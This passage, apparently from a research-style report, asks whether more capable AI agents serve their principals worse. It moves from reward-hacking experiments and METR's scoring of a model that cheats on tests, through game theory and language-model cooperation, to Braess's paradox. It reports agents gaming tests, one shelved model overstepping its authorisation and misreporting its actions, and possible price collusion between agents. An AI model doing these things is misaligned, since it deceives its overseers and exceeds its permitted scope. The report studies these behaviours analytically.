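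Training seems to explain much of the difference. DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but V3 then learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, does not infer a general effect of size from exploit rates, because models from different companies also differ in training.

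Other evidence suggests that more capable agents serve their principals better. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the instructions required. Almost every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, did better on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores therefore shrank with capability, though even the strongest models still had a gap.

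Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes honest failure, since a weak model may try to connect the features properly and fail. Some agents did take deliberate shortcuts, including one that wrote 2,900 lines of code to memorise the test inputs. The gap shows how far a user can trust a perfect test report, but it doesn't distinguish agents that couldn't do the work from agents that avoided it.

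Zhao's results are compatible with Beigi's because capability makes shortcuts easier to find and also makes honest work easier to do. Beigi's smallest model may have been too weak to use the loopholes, while the weaker agents in SpecBench could satisfy the visible tests but couldn't build software that worked as a whole. Thaman tested the second effect directly by making the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. All 13 models then used more exploits, and the rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.5.

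People also give more capable agents more work and harder tasks. If an upgrade halves the rate of exploits but people use the agent four times as much, the number of exploits doubles. In SpecBench, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. A company that upgrades its agent and then asks it for a much larger program may lose the reliability it gained.

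### One model, three measurements

When a model cheats on a test, its apparent capability depends on how the examiners score the cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended.

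METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

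The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every 89 days, that difference equals about 13 months of progress.

The lowest figure matters most to someone who expects the agent to follow the rules, because they can't use forbidden solutions. But it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The highest figure probably overstates the model's ability, since it may have cheated on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve. METR judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

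### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Internal tests found that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. It gave up early less often, but it could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

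Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Training may have rewarded persistence too much and respect for limits too little, much like the proxies in Pan's experiments that gave too little weight to something important. OpenAI hadn't established the cause when it shelved the model.

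This is one company's account of its own tests on one model, so it can't establish a trend. But OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and still judged that the gain in capability didn't make up for the loss of control.

### Is capability the cause, or the objective?

We can separate the effects of capability and target by changing one and keeping the other fixed. When Beigi and colleagues kept the flawed tests and trained larger models, hacking increased. When they took a partly trained model that was hacking 40 per cent of the time and began rewarding it for passing the complete tests, the rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 training steps, though the model was no less capable. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with the 164 it had originally taken to develop. The better target had changed the model's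 behaviour without removing its ability to exploit the flawed tests.

Thaman kept the models the same and closed loopholes in their environment, for example by protecting the scoring files and verifying each step. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

The flawed objective is the underlying fault, and capability helps determine whether it does any damage. The library would have kept lending if its agent had been weaker or had been given the right target. Greater capability therefore doesn't necessarily cause this kind of loss. These experiments also don't show how often it happens, because the researchers chose the flawed proxies and built or selected tasks with loopholes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reaches a similar view of the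 evidence on reward hacking, and identifies the main uncertainty as whether models would do it under natural conditions.

Designers are right to try to fix the objective, but they can't fix it completely. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, unless a proxy is trivial, it can prevent reward hacking altogether only if it ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true goal. The library's proxy ranked the first two actions correctly but failed on the third. A designer who can't foresee every action can limit how far the agent optimises, restrict what it can change, or check its work against something it hasn't seen.

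Developers also have to find out whether their corrections worked, because a fall in detected cheating could mean either that an agent serves its principal better or that it hides its cheating better. METR regarded GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

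## When other agents respond to what an agent can know and compute

A market trader can fill her van with umbrellas or with sunglasses. The right stock for the weather earns £100 and the wrong stock earns nothing. It rains on 60 per cent of days, so without a forecast she takes umbrellas and averages £60. If she follows a free forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, she averages £80. A forecast that is right half the time doesn't help her, but it does no harm, because she can ignore it and keep taking umbrellas.

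The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. If one source of information is a blurred copy of another, nobody who faces a decision alone can expect to do worse with the sharper source, whatever the decision is. As with the unused abilities discussed earlier, anyone who has the sharper source could blur it and do as well as they would have with the blurred copy. Blackwell's result assumes that the information is free, that the person draws the right conclusions from it, and that nothing else changes. The weather stays the same when a trader reads the forecast, but other agents may act differently once they know what she can find out.

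### Information that destroys insurance

Suppose two farmers each expect a harvest worth £10,000, but they know a flood will ruin one of the two, and each is equally likely to lose. If they sign an agreement to split the surviving harvest, each is sure of £5,000. But if the radio announces which field will flood before they sign, the farmer with the safe field refuses to share and ends up with £10,000, while the other gets nothing.

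Before the announcement, each farmer expected £5,000 on average whether or not they signed, but people who dislike risk prefer the certain sum. If the utility of money is its square root, the announcement lowers each farmer's expected utility from about 71 to 50. Both would have paid to keep the radio off until they had signed.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of loss in 1971. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003), who cite his result, identified industries in which public information has positive value and others in which it has negative value. Even for the farmers, the warning might be worth more than the insurance it destroyed if it gave them time to build a dyke.

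A private forecast can do the same damage. If one farmer hears it and the other knows that she has, he will infer from her willingness to share the risk that her field is the one that will flood. He will then refuse, and she will lose her insurance.

### Two vans and a narrow bridge

The same thing can happen in a game with only four outcomes. Ava and Ben drive their vans towards a bridge wide enough for only one. Each can wait or drive on. The table lists Ava's payoff first.

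| | Ben waits | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ava waits | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Ava drives on | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither can see the other in time, one equilibrium is for both to toss a coin to decide whether to wait or drive on. When Ava drives on half the time, Ben averages 1.5 whether he waits or drives on, so he has no reason to change, and the same is true of Ava. In the two other equilibria, one of them always drives on and the other always waits, but strangers have no obvious way to agree on who should wait.

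Now suppose Ben has a camera that shows him Ava's move before he makes his own, and Ava knows about it. If she drives on, he will wait, because waiting gives him 1 and driving on gives him 0. She therefore drives on and gets 3, while Ben gets 1, half a point less than he got without the camera. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give this as a standard case of harmful information. When moving first is an advantage, seeing the first move hurts the player who moves second. They also prove that almost any game can be changed slightly so that extra information becomes harmful, unless there are limits on which changes count.

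Ben can't solve the problem by promising to ignore the camera, because Ava knows that he will look. He would do better if he were unable to wait. If his brakes have failed and Ava can see it, she waits and he gets 3. But if both vans have lost their brakes, both drivers get 0. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain from being unable to give way. A salesman with no authority to lower the price may get a better deal than one who has it, if the customer believes him.

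If Ben keeps the camera secret, Ava goes on tossing her coin, Ben always makes the opposite move, and he averages 2. The secret camera therefore raises his average by half a point, but that average would fall by a whole point if Ava knew about it.

Neyman's *The Positive Value of Information* (1991) argues that economists mix up these two effects when they compare a game in which a player has the information with a separate game in which he lacks it. Neyman puts both situations into one larger game, in which the players are uncertain about what the others know. He proves that a player in such a game can't be worse off in equilibrium if only his own information improves.

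At the bridge, this means Ava knows what share of vans have cameras but can't tell which ones. If the share is below a third, there is still an equilibrium in which she tosses her coin, and the drivers without cameras drive on more often than before. Ben then averages 2 with a camera and 1.5 without one. If the share is above a third, Ava always drives on, and Ben gets 1 with or without a camera. A driver with a camera never does worse than one without, but the spread of cameras harms both. A study that compared the two groups would miss this loss.

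Information may also become harmful only beyond a certain amount. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses games in which a player can buy a chance of learning the opponent's move. In one of them, a little cheap information helps the buyer, but when information becomes cheap enough, the opponent switches more often to a safe move to avoid exploitation, and the buyer earns less. As in Rand and Stonedahl's hypothesis about the bar, the benefit rises and then falls.

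All these losses depend on a conflict of interest. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) describes a class of games in which more information benefits everyone, because one outcome is best for all the players. If Ava and Ben worked for the same firm and shared their takings equally, the camera's only effect would be to prevent crashes.

### Reasoning back from the last round

More computation can do the same kind of harm as more information. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The game is a social dilemma because each player gets more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

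Suppose Ava and Ben know they will play exactly ten rounds. If they always cooperate, they earn 30 each. But in the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so each gains by defecting. If both expect that, nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten, so they may as well defect in round nine too. The same argument applies to round eight and every round before it. Players who reason this way defect throughout and earn 10 each.

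Each step of this reasoning benefits a player only if the other doesn't take it too. If Ava alone plans to defect in round ten, she earns 32 points and Ben earns 27. If Ben does the same, they earn 28 each. Ava can then gain 2 points by defecting from round nine, until Ben does that too and both earn 26. As with the interview coaching, an upgrade helps an agent that gets it alone but hurts everyone if they all get it. In this game, each step that both players take lowers both scores by 2 points.

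A clever player doesn't have to end up here, because backward reasoning works well only against a partner who reasons the same way. Suppose Ben plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Ava's previous move. If Ava always defects, she earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 14. If she cooperates until the last round and then defects, she earns 32.

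Even slight doubt about a partner can make cooperation worthwhile. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) shows that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can explain why people in experiments cooperate in games with a known end. For example, suppose Ben either plays tit for tat or always defects, and Ava doesn't know which. If she plays tit for tat until round ten, the last round, and then defects, she earns 32 if Ben plays tit for tat and 9 if he always defects. If she always defects, she earns 14 or 10 respectively. The first plan earns more on average if the chance that Ben plays tit for tat is greater than one in 19.

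### Players who can't count to ten

Another way to restore cooperation is to limit what the players can compute. Neyman took this approach in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players want as many points as possible and know everything about the game, but their strategies can't exceed a set level of complexity, which may be very high.

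We can measure this complexity by imagining that each player sends a simple machine to play. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its state determines its move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. A machine that cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game, needs only two states.

To earn more against this partner than it would by cooperating in all ten rounds, a machine would have to cooperate nine times and then defect. It needs ten states to count the rounds. If a machine with nine states cooperates nine times, it must return to a state it has already used by round ten, so it cooperates again. The latest it can first defect is round nine. It then earns 24 points from the first eight rounds, 5 from the ninth and 1 from the tenth, for a total of 30, the same as for cooperating throughout. Cooperation in every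 round is therefore an equilibrium if both players' machines must have between two and nine states.

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that players with much larger memories can also cooperate, as long as the number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. If the players have exponentially many states, defection is the only equilibrium. A machine for a 100-round game might have 100², or 10,000, states, while 2¹⁰⁰ is more than 10³⁰. In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Neyman found that limiting just one of the two players in this way is enough. Machines of this size can easily count the rounds, so the proofs have the players follow long, complicated sequences of moves that use up the memory they would need for counting.

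These limits make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium. The limits also don't apply to language models, which can easily count to ten. But the theorems show that extra computing power can remove an equilibrium that is good for everyone, even when no player makes a mistake.

Researchers have also varied how much of a game language models can remember. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when it was shown one past round, and 25 per cent when it was shown 80. Three other models, from Google and Meta, cooperated almost every time regardless of how many rounds they were shown. None of the models reasoned before answering in these runs. *The Memory Curse* describes the resulting failures as unstable and different from run to run, so the models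 don't seem to have been planning around the last round.

### Reasoning models that keep their points

In 2025, two research groups reported that language models cooperate less when they reason. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pool. The game doubles the pool and splits it equally among the players. A contributor gets back only 50 of her own 100 points, but if everyone contributes, each player ends with 200.

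When OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 one-off games. When the researchers made it reason through 15 steps first, it contributed in only a third of them. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58 per cent. They then compared models from four companies with versions or successors that had built-in reasoning.

| Developer | Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
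|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | extended thinking | 93% |

Keeping the points is the right choice for a player who cares only about her own total and will never meet the others again, but the prompt didn't tell the models what to care about. In one of Li and Shirado's examples, GPT-4o's reasoning ended with a step about ensuring self-interest, an aim the prompt hadn't given it. The extra reasoning may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as its ability to pursue one. Claude's small decline suggests that reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

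Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds, without telling them in advance that the game would repeat. Each contribution added 100 points to the group's total, so a group could gain at most 4,000. Groups of four GPT-4o players gained 3,932 on average, and groups of four o1 players gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while the others contributed, but groups with more o1 players earned less. GPT-4o also contributed less as it learned what its partners were doing. With two players of each kind, cooperation settled below 50 per cent. As in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the ability that helped one player earn more reduced the group's earnings when every player had it.

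The other experiment let agents reward and punish one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to that group's pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it. In one of the groups, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The agents couldn't talk, and the researchers relabelled them every round, so none could build a reputation.

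Models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed the most, slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that people had contributed in a similar experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed the least, and its contributions fell towards zero over time. It once explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", though here too the prompt had set no goal.

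The results for o3-mini fit the paper's title less well. As its reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, its average contribution increased from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. But its earnings per round fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0, below the 40 tokens that agents earn if nobody contributes. Punishment takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished, so a group can contribute more and still earn less. The high-effort result comes from a single run because of the cost, so the fall may be partly chance.

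### Do newer models still behave this way?

The gap between reasoning and other models largely disappeared in a later test, because almost all of them defected. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was tested both with and without reasoning. In one-off games, all the recent models defected nearly every time, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

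Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which the 2025 experiments had not done. This may partly explain why GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's public goods game but only about 20 per cent in this one, although the games also differed in other ways, such as the number of players. The instruction makes the result easier to interpret, because every model was given the same goal and defection serves it. But it also means the experiment can't show what these models would do if their users cared about the other players.

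Companies' training choices seem to affect cooperation more than strategic ability does. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), leading models play competitive games in much the same way, close to the strategies recommended in game theory, but their rates of cooperation differ by a factor of 48. Anthropic's four leading models cooperated 69.0 to 71.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5 to 6.3 per cent of the time. If strategic skill alone produced defection, models with similar skill would cooperate at similar rates.

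Reasoning can also make a model better at recognising when cooperation is in its interest. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 took more account of their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. All three also cooperated every time in a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The models without reasoning did not always cooperate. Reasoning may only make models better at working out the payoffs, so the higher rate of cooperation in this game does not show that it makes them kinder.

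### When foresight protects the fish

Stronger models did better in a game that rewarded restraint over time. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a lake, a pasture or a river. In the lake version, the agents decide privately each month how much fish to catch, then see what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock never recovers.

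If five agents catch 20 tons each in the first month, they empty the lake. If they catch 10 tons each, the stock recovers each month, and after 12 months each agent has caught 120 tons. So even a completely selfish agent benefits from holding back, as long as the others do too.

Most of the models emptied the lake anyway. Weaker ones, such as Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, never kept a resource going for 12 months, and several exhausted it within the first month. GPT-4 succeeded in 7 per cent of runs, GPT-4-turbo in 40 per cent, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent and GPT-4o in 53 per cent. These models are old now, but the comparison goes against the claim that smarter agents do worse together.

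Piatti and colleagues also tested the models' skills separately. Models that were better at choosing a sustainable catch on their own, or at working out a safe limit from what they expected others to do, kept the resource going for longer. Telling agents what would happen if everyone took too much made the resource last four months longer on average. This suggests that many failures came more from poor foresight than from greed.

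Discussion also helped. Four of the better models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they couldn't talk. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate dropped from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Equal power may be another condition for success. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents shared a pool of money that doubled each round, up to a limit of $120. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full. The more unequal their power was, the earlier and more often the pool collapsed.

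### Repetition, punishment and contracts

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, foresight hurts the players because they know which round is the last. If they don't know, the same foresight can support cooperation. Suppose that after each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so the game lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, Ava expects 15 points if she cooperates and 9 if she defects from the start. A player who looks ahead will cooperate, while one who considers only the current round will defect for 5 points and score less on average over the whole game. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent.

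Experiments with people support this account. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave participants an intelligence test and sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups that were otherwise similar. The groups then played repeated games with an uncertain end. With experience, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate much more than the lower-scoring ones. The difference was largest in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. The weaker models in GovSim failed at this same trade-off.

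Reasoning back from a game's known end and keeping one's points in a one-off game require the same skill. Whether that skill helps or hurts the players depends on whether today's behaviour can affect tomorrow's payoff, not on how capable they are. Punishment, reputation and enforceable agreements can all create that link.

Tewolde and colleagues compared several of these arrangements using the same models. In one, a model played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. In another, it met new partners and saw their past behaviour. In others, it could hand its decision to a mediator, which might cooperate only if every other player had also handed over their decision, or sign a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. The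 last column gives the result after a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned more.

| Arrangement | Share of possible gain | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their own record | 32% | not tested |
| New partners, with a fuller record | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
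| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition for users made outcomes worse in the one-off games because it removed the more generous models. Under the other arrangements, it favoured models that cooperated with partners that also cooperated. GPT-4o had cooperated most in the one-off games, but with mediators it achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 87 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. Gemini achieved 85 per cent without reasoning, so reasoning before each move explains little of the gap.

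In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, though everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium. Showing players a partner's record sustained much less cooperation than having them play with the same partner again. Cooperation seemed slightly lower when the record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the two figures, so it is only a hint that the extra information did harm.

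Communication helps only if agents can use it to act at the right time. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes six AI agents that ran fishing companies for 35 rounds, each trying to maximise its own catch. In one version, the agents told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, they also shared how they would respond if conditions changed, and software combined these signals before the next decision. In both versions, the agents reduced the fish stock from about 2,500 to fewer than 200 early on. The stock never recovered in the first version, which ended with 29 fish and a total profit of $25,324. In the second, the agents rebuilt the stock to 701 and earned $44,100.

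Chopra concludes that better interaction solves the problem and better reasoning doesn't. His experiment supports only the claim about interaction, because the agents were equally capable in both versions. He was also testing a system his own group had designed.

Better cooperation among agents can harm the people around them. If two shops use software agents to set their prices, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means undercutting the other shop. Agents clever enough to sustain cooperation would keep prices high, so customers would be better off with agents that always defected. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could encourage this kind of collusion.

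## Why well-informed route choices can slow everyone down

Drivers on a busy road slow each other down, even though they don't bargain with one another or build reputations. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can therefore make everyone's journey longer, a result known as Braess's paradox. Telling drivers about a road that none of them knew existed has the same effect as opening one, so it can also make everyone's journey longer.

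### A short cut for 4,000 drivers

In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning. They can go through town A or town B, and each route has one narrow road and one wide road. A narrow road takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, while a wide road always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and second on the route through B.

The drivers split evenly. With 2,000 on each route, the narrow roads take 20 minutes and the whole journey takes 65. If more drivers took one route, it would become slower and some of them would switch.

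Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes almost no time, so a driver can use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The first driver to try this gets to work in 40 minutes. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on a wide road. Each driver therefore does best to take both narrow roads, whatever the others do. When they all do this, the journey takes 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take 85 minutes, so nobody switches back.

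None of the drivers has made a mistake. They would each save 15 minutes if they all ignored the link, but then any one of them could save another 25 minutes by using it.

### Drivers who don't know about the link

Suppose most maps leave out the link, so only some drivers know about it. Those drivers all use it, and the others split evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers who know of the link | Their journey (minutes) | Other drivers' journey | Average |
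|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Drivers who know about the link always arrive sooner than those who don't, so the one-agent upgrade always helps the driver who gets it. When 500 drivers know, the average journey is slightly shorter than when nobody knew. Once more than 1,000 know, the average is longer than it was originally, and once more than 2,500 know, even the drivers who use the link take longer than they did when nobody knew about it. The population upgrade, in which every driver learns about the link, adds 15 minutes to everyone's journey.

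Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues developed a general theory of this effect in *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016). In their model, groups of drivers know different roads, and each driver takes the fastest route she knows. An informational Braess paradox occurs if one group learns of more roads while nobody else's knowledge changes, and that group's own journeys get longer, regardless of what happens to other drivers' journeys.

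Learning about more roads can slow drivers down even in networks where Braess's original paradox can't occur. In one example, a group of drivers can take either a direct road or a two-stage route. The group then learns of a better road for the first stage, one that a second group already uses. The first group crowds onto that road, and the second group leaves it for the direct road, which the first group also needs. Everyone's travel time rises from 2.5 to 2.75 units.

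Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out which networks can't produce the paradox. These are networks in which every route has at least one road that no other route uses, such as three separate motorways between two cities, and networks made by joining several of these end to end. Any other network will produce the paradox under some pattern of delays. Few real road networks meet either condition, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out and that route-guidance apps may make traffic worse. But their theorem doesn't show whether, or how often, delays on real roads follow a pattern that causes the paradox.

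The result also depends on how we measure performance. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) shows that under an alternative definition of performance, no network suffers from the informational paradox. *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) notes that the original paradox appears in many models of transport networks, but that it might exist only in theory, since drivers who rely on apps and past experience might never settle into the slow equilibrium.

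### How large the loss can be

Game theorists measure the harm with the price of anarchy, which is the average journey time when drivers choose their own fastest routes divided by the shortest average a planner could achieve by assigning routes. In 2002, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this ratio is never more than 4/3 if the delay on each road is linear, meaning that each extra driver on that road adds the same amount of time.

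An example based on the work of the economist Arthur Pigou reaches this limit. A thousand drivers choose between a wide road and a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour, while the narrow one takes an hour if they all use it and proportionally less if fewer do. The narrow road is never slower, so they all take it and spend 60 minutes. If a planner sent half of them along each road, the average would be 45 minutes, so the drivers' own choices make the average trip 4/3 as long as it would be under the planner.

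In Braess's network, the planner would send 500 drivers over the link, for an average trip of 64.7 minutes. When drivers choose for themselves, they spend 80 minutes, about 24 per cent more.

The bound also means that if delays are linear, telling every driver about every road can lengthen the average journey by at most a third, however large the network is. The average journey can't be shorter than the planner's best before drivers learn about a new road, and it can't be more than a third longer than that once they all know every road.

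Traffic on real roads often flows freely until the road is nearly full and then jams, so delays don't rise linearly with traffic. Suppose the journey time on Pigou's narrow road rises with the tenth power of the traffic. If everyone uses it, the journey still takes 60 minutes, but a planner could cut the average to about 17 minutes by sending 21 per cent of the drivers along the wide road. The price of anarchy is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

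### Making drivers count the delay they cause

When all 4,000 drivers are using the link, a driver who switches to the wide road from A loses five minutes but saves each of the others a hundredth of a minute on the second narrow road, or about 40 minutes in total. She has no reason to switch, because the delay she causes by using the link falls on the other drivers.

A toll can change a driver's decision even though she still knows about the link. Suppose drivers value a minute at 20 pence and the city charges £4.50 to use the link, which is worth 22.5 minutes. When 500 drivers use it, their journey takes 45 minutes, and the toll makes it equivalent to 67.5. The old routes also take 67.5 minutes, so nobody wants to switch. The average journey takes 64.7 minutes, the lowest a planner could achieve. Drivers are still slightly worse off than before the link opened if the city keeps the money.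 If the city splits it equally among all drivers, each gets back about 56 pence, worth 2.8 minutes, and ends up slightly better off.

Designers of software agents can go further and change the agents' goals. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer describe tolls as a special case of giving agents a new goal. They simulated computer networks with five to 18 routers. In the usual method, each router sends its data packets along the path that is best for those packets. They gave this method an unrealistic advantage by giving it immediate access to the recent load on every router.

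The rival routers tried to reduce how much the traffic for a particular destination added to the network's total cost, compared with a network where that traffic had never existed. Wolpert and Tumer call this measure "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. They could have told each router to reduce the total cost directly, but in a large network a router would have difficulty detecting its own effect among everyone else's traffic. The rival routers estimated the effect of each choice with a crude learning method that looked up the most similar past situation.

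The table gives the average cost per packet in a network like Braess's, with and without an extra link.

| Traffic load | Cheapest path, no link | Cheapest path, link | New goal, no link | New goal, link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 31.0 | 55.6 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 61.1 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 87.4 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

In light traffic, the link helped both kinds of router. In heavy traffic, it raised the cost by up to 21 per cent for routers that chose the lowest-cost path, but by less than 2 per cent for those with the new goal. Across all the networks, the cost was up to 32 per cent higher for routers that chose the lowest-cost path than for those with the new goal.

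Wolpert and Tumer's claim that their learners won despite having less information is only partly true, because in these tests a version with full information about the loads made about half of the learners' decisions. Without that help, the learners did about as well as the cheapest-path routers in the network shown in the table, and worse in a larger network where routers had more choices.

The full-information version that helped the learners is a better test of what causes the loss. It had the load data for every router, as the cheapest-path routers did, but pursued the new goal. The learners could do no better than this version, and in the larger network they improved when it made more of their decisions. So better information improved results once the routers had a suitable goal. The loss came from routers ignoring the harm their choices did to others, and a designer could remove most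 of it without making the routers less capable.

A navigation company would find this harder, because customers it sent on slower routes for the public good might switch to a rival.

### Acting on old information

Delayed information can cause a different loss, even among agents that would share resources well if their information were current. The shoppers with the queue app had this problem because they were all reacting to the queues of a minute earlier. Huberman and Hogg began to study it in 1988 with a model of programs competing for computing resources.

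Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out the model for two resources. Each program reconsiders its choice at random moments and picks the resource that seems to offer the higher payoff. If f is the share of programs using the first resource, then

rate of change of f = α(ρ − f)

where α is how often each program reconsiders and ρ is the chance that it will prefer the first resource. With perfect, immediate information, f settles at the point where both resources pay equally. If the programs see f as it was some time ago, f can swing back and forth or vary chaotically, and performance falls.

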